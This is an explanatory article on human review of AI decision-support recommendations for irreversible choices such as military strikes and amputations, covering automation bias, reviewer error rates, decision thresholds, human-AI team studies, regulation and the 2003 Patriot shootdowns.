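# Human review of AI recommendations for lethal or irreversible decisions

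## What the human reviewer is asked to do

In human review of AI recommendations, software called a decision-support system analyses data and recommends an action but does not carry it out. A person, the reviewer, must approve the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and may refuse it. Armed forces use this arrangement to choose targets, hospitals to choose treatments and banks to release payments. It matters most when the decision is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its main effect, as with a strike, an amputation or a settled payment.

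### From data to action in two cases

Suppose an army's targeting software flags a two-storey building at the edge of a town as an enemy command post. The building is invented, but the steps follow an illustrative case in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The software combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and residents' social media posts about unusual movement. It places the building on a ranked list, with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of the harm a strike would do to nearby civilians and civilian structures.

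A targeting officer selects the building and asks for ways to strike it, and the software pairs available aircraft with suitable munitions. Then new intelligence indicates that the occupants are about to leave. The officer asks again, this time only for aircraft already overhead. The bomb they carry has a larger blast radius, which changes the estimate of civilian harm. The officer, the commander who can authorise the strike and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the enemy escapes against the added danger to the neighbours. If the commander approves, an aircraft drops the bomb.

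The medical case is also invented. A man with diabetes comes into hospital with a badly infected foot. The hospital's software compares his blood tests, photographs of the wound and scans of the arteries in his leg with the records of earlier patients, and recommends amputating below the knee rather than trying to reopen the arteries. His surgeon examines the foot, looks at the scans herself, perhaps calls a vascular specialist, and talks to the patient, who has to consent. If she and the patient agree to the amputation, she performs it the next morning.

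The surgeon has a large advantage over the officer because her patient is in the room, and she can check the recommendation against evidence the software never had. The officer may know the building only through the same sensors that fed the software. But both receive a finished proposal, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The surgeon's screen lists two options, amputating or opening the arteries. Six weeks of antibiotics and wound care might be a third option, but she will consider it only if she thinks of it herself.

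### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The targeting software in the first case cannot fire a weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human input. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) place both kinds of system in a four-phase targeting cycle. Commanders set objectives, their staffs develop target lists and choose the means of attack, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the effect. Autonomous weapons operate only during the mission, but decision-support systems contribute to several phases, so they can shape a decision to use force long before an attack.

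Autonomous weapons differ from decision support in how much the operator decides, not in whether they use AI. Some experts class landmines, which contain no AI, as autonomous weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a remotely operated drone may leave every decision about targets and force to its operator, while the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. By this test, Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli army used in Gaza to help identify people and sites as targets, are decision support. So is Maven, the software that US forces used in the Iran war of 2026.

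Blanchard and Bruun observe that a decision-support system's mistake causes harm only if a person acts on it. If the system mistakes a farmhouse for a command post, the reviewer can still stop the attack, whereas an autonomous weapon that made the same mistake could attack at once. This chance to stop an error is the main reason for having a reviewer.

That reason holds only if the review has some effect. Blanchard and Bruun warn that over-reliance can turn the human into a "passive approver" of the system's recommendations. Whether the building is attacked then depends on the software, much as it would with an autonomous weapon, even though a person formally made the decision. The distinction is also less clear because an operator may supervise an autonomous weapon and be able to override it, although the weapon does not need her consent to attack.

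### Four outcomes and two biases

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or refuses it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | The strike hits a command post; the amputation saves the patient's life | The command post keeps working; the infection spreads and the patient may die |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | The strike kills a family; the patient loses a leg that treatment could have saved | The family lives; the patient keeps his leg |

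A reviewer's detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that she refuses, and her false veto rate is the share of right recommendations that she refuses. Both are needed to judge her record. A reviewer who refuses everything scores 100 per cent on both, and the effect is the same as not using the software. A reviewer who approves everything scores zero on both.

The reviewer has to judge whether a strike is justified as well as whether the target is correctly identified. A nomination can identify a building correctly and still be wrong as a recommendation to strike, because the expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain or because the intelligence is three days old.

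Automation bias is relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy and the other evidence warrant. In research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, psychologists distinguished two kinds of error that it leads to. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. For example, the officer recommends the farmhouse for a strike although the images in front of him show washing on the line. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the software has no record of a clinic next door, and the officer, seeing no warning, does not look for one. Omission errors are easy to miss in any count of reviews because the reviewer has nothing to accept or refuse when the software does not raise a problem.

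The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting or discounting a recommendation because it comes from a machine, even when it is right. For example, a surgeon might reject an AI system's advice to amputate but would accept the same advice, based on the same evidence, from a colleague.

A single bad outcome does not establish either bias. A reviewer can accept a wrong recommendation without having relied on it too much if the software had a long record of accuracy and every other source agreed with it. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel in the office of the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar distinction in Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report of May 2026. He said investigators looking into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind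 it. To show bias, a researcher needs many decisions and a way to vary the source or quality of the advice while keeping the rest of the evidence the same.

### What irreversibility changes

When a commander or surgeon reviews an AI recommendation, the review is the last point at which an error can be corrected. Most office software, by contrast, is designed on the assumption that people can repair their mistakes. If a bank wrongly blocks a card payment, the customer will usually complain, and the bank can release the payment an hour later.

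Reviewers also get little feedback on their own decisions. After a strike, analysts assess whether the attack was effective, which is a different question from whether the building was a command post. If the commander refuses the strike, the occupants drive away and he may never find out who they were. The surgeon can send the amputated leg to a pathologist, but no laboratory test can show whether the foot would have healed. Even the causes of a widely reported disaster may take months to establish. A US strike hit an Iranian elementary school in February 2026. Lyngaas reported that in May the Pentagon was still investigating and it was not yet clear whether AI had played any role. Without feedback, a reviewer can develop a habit of accepting too many recommendations, or too few, and never have it corrected.

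The costs of acting and waiting are unequal too, and a little algebra shows how this bears on the decision. Let *p* be the probability, in the reviewer's judgment, that the recommendation is right. Let *G* be what she gains by acting on a right recommendation instead of waiting, and *H* the harm she does by acting on a wrong one. Acting is better than waiting when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*G* + *H*).

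If a wrongful strike would do as much harm as a rightful one would do good, the reviewer should act on the recommendation whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If the harm would be nine times the good, she needs to be more than 90 per cent sure that the recommendation is right. When people can undo an action, the harm from a mistake is small and a lower standard will do.

Doubt alone is not a sufficient reason for a reviewer to refuse. Refusing often keeps the choice open, since the officer can order another surveillance flight and decide tomorrow. But waiting can also be irreversible, as when the infection reaches the patient's bloodstream or the enemy commander leaves and directs an attack from somewhere else. That kind of delay makes *G* larger and lowers the confidence the reviewer needs. In the first case, the news that the target is about to move increases the expected harm from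 waiting, while the larger bomb increases the harm from a mistake. The confidence level on the officer's screen is at most evidence about *p*, so he and his own commander have to supply the other two quantities.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias as a tendency they should remain aware of, but it has no matching provision on algorithm aversion and sets no required detection rate. The power to reverse an output also does little once an irreversible action, such as an amputation, has been carried out.

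The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the targeting officer. The duties for civilian reviewers do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

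Military reviewers work under the law of armed conflict, which makes commanders responsible for minimising civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use. According to Lyngaas, the law sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process commanders may use AI. The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012 and updated it in January 2023 without changing its core, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department has left the meaning of "appropriate" open to interpretation.

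Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that this policy covers weapons but not the software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. They argue that policymakers have neglected this software because they wrongly presume that it preserves human judgment, since it only shapes the use of force. They want a revised directive that makes one named person accountable for each engagement and requires operators to carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the cycle.

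The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that identify potential targets and cue them to an operator. That definition covers software inside a weapon system, but it fits less well with a program like the one in the officer's case, which merges intelligence at headquarters into a target list for any aircraft to act on later. The Pentagon told CNN that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. That position leaves open how thoroughly they should check each nominated target.

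In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, the president ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked how the department would mitigate them if the new text compressed testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the update.

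The Pentagon did revise a separate document, the military's targeting doctrine, approving the changes in April 2026 without publishing them, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A strike that needs a reviewer's approval does not happen if she is busy or unsure, but one she only monitors may go ahead unless she intervenes. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

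The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers decision support. The United States launched it in 2023, and dozens of other states have endorsed it. These states accept that they should train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its limits and mitigate automation bias. The declaration is non-binding and has no means of enforcement.

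The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, a group of governmental experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called on the convention's review conference to allow one year for negotiating a binding protocol.

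The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a binding agreement. States gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, citing The Guardian, mostly blames Russian delay and adds that Britain, France, Germany and Japan also preferred a non-binding text.

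RBC-Ukraine also mentions a report from September that American and Russian delegates had removed a UN draft's requirement that a human check AI-identified targets before a strike. If this second-hand account is accurate, the draft lost an almost exact description of the targeting officer's task. Blanchard and Bruun say states could bring decision-support systems into the existing talks, start a separate process for them, or make no special arrangement.

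## How much error a review can remove

The effect of a human review depends on how often the software is wrong, how often the reviewer catches its errors (the detection rate), and how often the reviewer rejects correct recommendations (the false veto rate). Requiring a human to check every target therefore does not determine how many wrong strikes the check will prevent. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warned that just including a person is unlikely to stop a system from producing harmful outcomes.

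### Counting the errors that get through

Suppose the software makes *N* recommendations, of which a share *w* is wrong. The reviewer refuses wrong ones at detection rate *d* and right ones at false veto rate *v*. Then

wrong recommendations approved = *N* × *w* × (1 − *d*)

right actions lost = *N* × (1 − *w*) × *v*

In a hypothetical headquarters, software nominates 1,000 targets, 10 per cent of them wrong. With a detection rate of 30 per cent, the targeting officer stops 30 of the 100 wrong nominations and approves 70. With a false veto rate of 5 per cent, he refuses 45 of the 900 right ones and approves 855. Of the 925 strikes he approves, 70 are wrong, or 7.6 per cent. His review has cut the error share by about a quarter, but it has also prevented 45 attacks on real targets.

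Suppose another officer took his place and refused 7.5 per cent of the nominations by drawing lots, without reading any. She would also approve 925, so a commander who looked only at approval rates could not tell the two officers apart. On average, only 7.5 of her 75 refusals would fall on wrong nominations, so 92.5 wrong strikes would go ahead and the error share would stay at 10 per cent.

The error share falls only if *d* is greater than *v*. A reviewer can always catch more errors by refusing more recommendations, but if she cannot tell right ones from wrong ones, her false veto rate rises just as fast. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyzes oversight with signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell a signal from noise from how readily she reports one. The officer who draws lots could refuse half the list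 without being any better at telling a command post from a farmhouse.

Approval rates in real hospitals are just as hard to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of its flags at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or begun checking less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too coarse a measure to show how many flags were wrong.

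To measure *d*, an organisation has to know which recommendations were wrong, and after an irreversible decision it often does not. It can test reviewers by adding recommendations it knows are wrong, called seeded errors, to the queue. However, reviewers may catch fewer errors in daily work, where errors are rarer than in a test.

### How sure the reviewer must be

The reviewer should act when *p*, the probability that the recommendation is right, exceeds *H* / (*G* + *H*). To combine that rule with these counts, call the cost of a wrong action *Cw* instead of *H*, and the cost of wrongly refraining *Cm* instead of *G*. The rule then reads

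*p* > *Cw* / (*Cw* + *Cm*).

With *Cw* twenty times *Cm*, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95 per cent. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) use the same rule to model radiologists' diagnoses in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, and let the ratio differ from one radiologist to another. Two competent reviewers with the same evidence can therefore reach different decisions even if both read it correctly.

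Suppose refusing a right nomination counts as one unit of harm and a wrong strike counts as twenty. At that ratio, the invented headquarters' software, which is right 90 per cent of the time, is not accurate enough for any nomination to clear the threshold without further evidence. The nominations the officer approves are right 92.4 per cent of the time, which is still too low. Approving the whole list would cause 2,000 units of harm, the officer's review reduces that to 1,445, and refusing the whole list would cause 900. The army would therefore do less harm by ignoring the software, unless the officer could detect more than 57 per cent of the wrong nominations without refusing more of the right ones.

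If blocking a right action did as much harm as allowing a wrong one, this reviewer would be worse than no reviewer, since he stops 30 wrong actions but also 45 right ones. Whether a reviewer is worth having therefore depends on what he is reviewing.

The harm from a wrong decision depends on whether people act or refrain, and rejecting a recommendation can sometimes mean acting. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. Because rejecting it led to an irreversible act, the crew needed more certainty to overrule the system than to accept its output.

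So far the calculation treats a refusal as final, but the reviewer can often decide again tomorrow. Let *q* be the chance that the opportunity disappears in the meantime, and suppose that tomorrow's evidence will settle the question. Ignoring any other cost of delay, a refusal that turns out to be mistaken costs only *q* × *Cm* on average, and the threshold rises to

*Cw* / (*Cw* + *q* × *Cm*).

With the same costs as before and a 10 per cent chance of losing the target overnight, the officer should be 99.5 per cent sure before he approves. If the occupants are certain to leave tonight, *q* is 1 and the threshold falls back to 95 per cent.

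The higher threshold is justified only if waiting brings new evidence. A surgeon who postpones an amputation for two days of antibiotics will learn whether the infection responds. An officer who postpones a strike when no surveillance flight is available, however, will face the same choice tomorrow with the same *p*, and may have lost the target. A reviewer who refuses so as to wait should be able to say what she expects to learn.

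### Why the reviewer needs evidence of her own

An officer who sees only the software's nominations and their confidence levels cannot tell the right buildings from the wrong ones among those marked "90 per cent". She will refuse about the same share of both, so *d* equals *v* and she removes no error. She can do better by refusing buildings with low confidence levels, if those buildings are more often wrong. But the programmers could put the same cut-off into the software and get the same result without her.

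Her colleague has the same list and a team of observers who watch each building for an hour. In this invented case, the observers report soldiers at 90 per cent of real command posts and at 20 per cent of other buildings. Before their report, the odds that a nomination is right are 9 to 1. A report of soldiers multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which raises the probability that the nomination is right to 97.6 per cent, above the 95 per cent threshold. A report of no soldiers multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.8, or one eighth, which lowers the probability to 53 per cent.

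If he approves only what the observers confirm, his detection rate is 80 per cent and his false veto rate is 10 per cent. Of the 830 strikes he approves, 20 are wrong, or 2.4 per cent. The total loss falls to 490 units, well below the 900 for refusing everything. He achieves this because the observers can contradict the software, and he need not be more careful or more intelligent than the officer with the bare list.

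*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that lists four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, self-control, suitable motives and "epistemic access", or enough knowledge to recognise an error. The officer with the bare list can stop any strike and lacks only the knowledge to recognise an error.

The second source helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the software's. If a dummy antenna has fooled the software and a few parked army lorries fool the observers at the same site, the observers' confirmation is worth much less than a factor of 4.5. If an analyst has already entered the observers' report into the software, counting it again as confirmation adds no information. The same limit applies to a second human reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

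A reviewer can also correct the software when both look at the same image, because she may have a skill it lacks. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, study how such differences can make a pair perform better than either member. The 2024 version of their paper gives an example with 25 decisions. The AI gets 13 wrong and the human 15, but both are wrong on only 5. If the pair chose the right answer whenever either member had it, they would make 5 mistakes instead of the AI's 13. If the human had been wrong on all 13 decisions the AI got wrong, choosing between their answers could not have corrected any of them.

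*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) argues that when the correlation between human and AI errors exceeds a certain limit, no method of combining their answers and confidence levels can outperform the better of the human and the AI. The formula for this limit is exact only when both perform close to chance, and it excludes discussions that produce a new answer, so it offers no practical cut-off for a skilled surgeon.

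Agarwal and colleagues tested the value of independent evidence by asking 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, the image with AI predictions, the image with the patient's clinical history, and all three. The AI, which saw only the images, was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, while the clinical history did. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists because most chest conditions have no definitive test.

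The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, which helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was unsure. In the model that best fits the data, they gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction and their own impression as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. The officer would make the second mistake by multiplying the odds by 4.5 for a report the software had already used.

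### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27).

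The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73 per cent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. On the birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

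The counts in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) show how this happens. The paper reanalyses seven clinical datasets in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final diagnosis. Five of the AI systems were simulated. The first two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts and treat a wrong AI answer as detected when the final diagnosis was right.

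| Task | Detection rate | False veto rate | Clinicians alone, accuracy | AI alone, accuracy | Clinicians with AI, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 66% | 20% | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 29% | 17% | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 86% | 11% | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 49% | 16% | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 39% | 10% | 78% | 81% | 80% |
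| Endoscopy, colitis | 63% | 10% | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 42% | 5% | 77% | 73% | 80% |

The human and AI together were more accurate than either alone in only three of the seven: the spinal X-rays, colitis and colorectal lesions. The radiologists reading knee scans caught two thirds of the AI's errors but overruled so many of its correct answers that they were less accurate than the AI alone. The colorectal specialists caught fewer than half of the AI's errors but were more accurate than the AI alone because they rarely overruled a correct answer.

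In the four datasets where the pair fell short of the AI, clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis against right advice far more often than they gave up a right diagnosis for wrong advice. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer may have made them less willing to change it. The accuracy scores also count every error equally. The knee radiologists corrected 203 wrong answers and made 249 right ones wrong, a net loss on that scale. If a wrong approval did twenty times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the same record would be a large gain.

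Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI, and find the same pattern as the 2024 meta-analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This makes it less likely that the losses in the 2024 meta-analysis were already fading. That had seemed possible because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out, the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

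The second figure comes from the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage. The results also vary widely between experiments, so no one can predict from either average how a particular hospital or headquarters will do.

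If the law or the army's own rules forbid software to order a strike, it may be more relevant to compare a targeting officer who uses AI with one who works without it than with the AI alone. Both meta-analyses find that people do better with AI than without. People and AI can also do separate parts of a task, instead of a person approving or refusing a finished recommendation. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the task this way, and in more than 95 per cent of the systems it covered, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the task was associated with better results, though the comparison cannot show that the division caused them. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most of their X-ray cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

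## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

A reviewer's own evidence helps only if she looks at it and lets it change her mind. In experiments where a machine gave them an answer, pilots, students and radiologists often didn't look at their own evidence, or looked at it and accepted the machine's answer anyway.

### From a wrong recommendation to an approval

Suppose the targeting officer's software has mistaken a farmhouse for a command post. The officer sees the nomination before he has looked at any images, so it becomes the starting point for his judgment. People who start from a given answer tend to adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median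 estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. A nomination marked "90 per cent" is far more informative than a wheel, and the officer is right to give it weight, but it influences him just as much when the software is wrong.

An officer reviewing a building that software has nominated as a target searches less for other evidence. Without the software, he would have had to go through images, intercepts and reports to find a target, and he might have noticed washing on the line, a sign that a family lives there. Now he can approve the building without opening any of that material. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes the core of the problem as people using the automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it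 through. If the officer does search, the nomination can also influence what he looks for. He may check for vehicles near the building and never ask whether a family lives there.

Even if the reviewer opens the image with the washing in it, he may notice the washing but give it too little weight, reasoning that soldiers have laundry too. Or he may look at it without registering it because he is already thinking about which aircraft to use. An investigator who found that he had opened the image could not tell which had happened, or whether he had checked it properly and made a reasonable mistake.

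In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed two bodies of research that had developed separately, one on complacency, in which operators monitor an automated process too little, and the other on automation bias in decisions. They argue that attention plays a central part in both. In the decision experiments, some participants followed the machine's wrong diagnosis even after calling up every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

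The last step takes place over weeks. If forty nominations in a row seem to have been right, the officer will probably check the forty-first less carefully. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a loop in which an operator who skips a check, and sees nothing bad happen, becomes more willing to skip the next one. Noticing a failure makes him check more. But the officer may never learn that the strike hit a farmhouse, and then he counts it as another success for the software.

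Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and neither practice nor instructions reliably removed them. Complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention.

### Why more reliable software can lead to more missed errors

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how constant reliability in an automated system affects whether people notice its failures. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while the system monitored the engines and corrected faults, and they had to step in whenever it failed to correct one. They noticed about a third of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it kept switching between high and low. People who only had to monitor the engines missed very few.

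Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare, even if no machine is giving advice. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. A reviewer of very accurate software is also looking for something rare, because the software seldom makes errors.

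So when software improves, the share of its errors that reviewers miss can rise. The number they miss may rise too, if the larger share outweighs the drop in errors. Take the invented headquarters with 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, and suppose this time that the officer catches 60 per cent of the errors and approves 40 wrong strikes. The army then installs a better version that makes only 50 errors, but he relies on it so heavily that he catches just 10 per cent of them. He now approves 45 wrong strikes, so the better software has led to more deaths.

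This reversal has a limit, because a reviewer cannot miss more errors than the software makes. Let *w* be the old error rate, *w′* the new one and *d* the old detection rate. The number of wrong approvals can rise only if

*w′* > *w* × (1 − *d*), which is the same as *d* > 1 − *w′*/*w*.

If the software's error rate halves, more errors can get through than before only if reviewers used to catch more than half of the errors. An officer who caught 30 of the original 100 errors let 70 through. With the new version he would let through 50 at most, even if he stopped reading the nominations. The risk that better software leads to more missed errors is therefore greatest in organisations whose reviewers were doing well.

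Checking less is not always a mistake, either. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often he ought to check. A check is worth making when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its own cost:

*w* × *s* × *Cw* > *k*,

where *s* is the chance that the check exposes an error, *Cw* is the cost of a wrong action and *k* is the cost of checking, including any right actions it delays. Let a wrong strike cost 20 units, as before, and let a check cost half a unit and expose 80 per cent of errors. If 10 per cent of nominations are wrong, each check prevents 1.6 units of harm on average and is well worth making. If 2 per cent are wrong, it prevents 0.32 units and is not. But if a wrong strike costs 200 units, the check prevents 3.2 units, and the officer should make it even with the better software. Someone who learned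 how much to check from payments that the bank could recall would check too little here.

### Simulated cockpits

In a study by Mosier and colleagues, 25 airline pilots flew a simulator modelled on a computerised cockpit. At several points the automation failed without warning, for example by not loading a new altitude. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures, although the correct information was on their displays. Later in the flight, a message reported an engine fire while the engine's other readings stayed normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down.

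They had said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to establish that there was a fire. Afterwards, about two thirds of them remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. An investigator who asks a reviewer what she checked before approving a strike may therefore get a sincere but false answer.

The shutdowns are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. An airliner can fly on its remaining engine, but ignoring a real fire may kill everyone on board, so a pilot might sensibly shut down an engine that he thought was probably fine. This does not excuse the missed altitude changes, which the pilots could have checked with a glance, or explain the false memories.

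*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simpler experiment that did include people working without an automated aid. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had the aid, which told them when to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

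Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41 per cent) of the six events it did not announce. Students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent) of the same six, so the events were not hard to see. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, a detection rate of about 35 per cent. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aid gave correct instructions 94 per cent of the time, but these students put the figure at about 82 per cent on average. They still relied on it too much, perhaps because following it took less effort than checking it. Telling a reviewer that the software makes mistakes may therefore change her opinion of it without changing how she uses it.

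The students with the aid still performed better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it, because it helped them with the other 88 events. But if following a wrong instruction had been ten times as harmful as missing a gauge, they would have been better off without the aid.

In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Adding a second crew member, ordering participants to verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference to either figure. Participants who were taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they did not miss fewer events.

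The students had to operate a joystick and had nothing at stake. Some might have checked more if mistakes had mattered, but soldiers in a real war have made similar mistakes despite having the strongest reasons to get the answer right.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar detects. The system can fire interceptors automatically or leave the launch to the crew. In late March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

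The British Ministry of Defence published its findings on the Tornado in 2004. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was attacking them. They had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given the crew a fuller picture of the airspace. According to the ministry, the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not concentrate on teaching them to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

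In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board observed that with so many friendly aircraft passing so many batteries, even a very rare fault could cause a shootdown. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

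The share of alarms that are false depends on how many friendly aircraft the software encounters for each enemy missile. Suppose the software recognises every real missile and mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 encounters. In a war with 1,000 enemy missiles and 100,000 friendly encounters, it raises 1,010 alarms, of which 10, or about 1 per cent, are false. In a war with 10 missiles and the same number of friendly encounters, it raises 20 alarms, and half of them are false. A crew trained for the first war would trust the same software far too much in the second.

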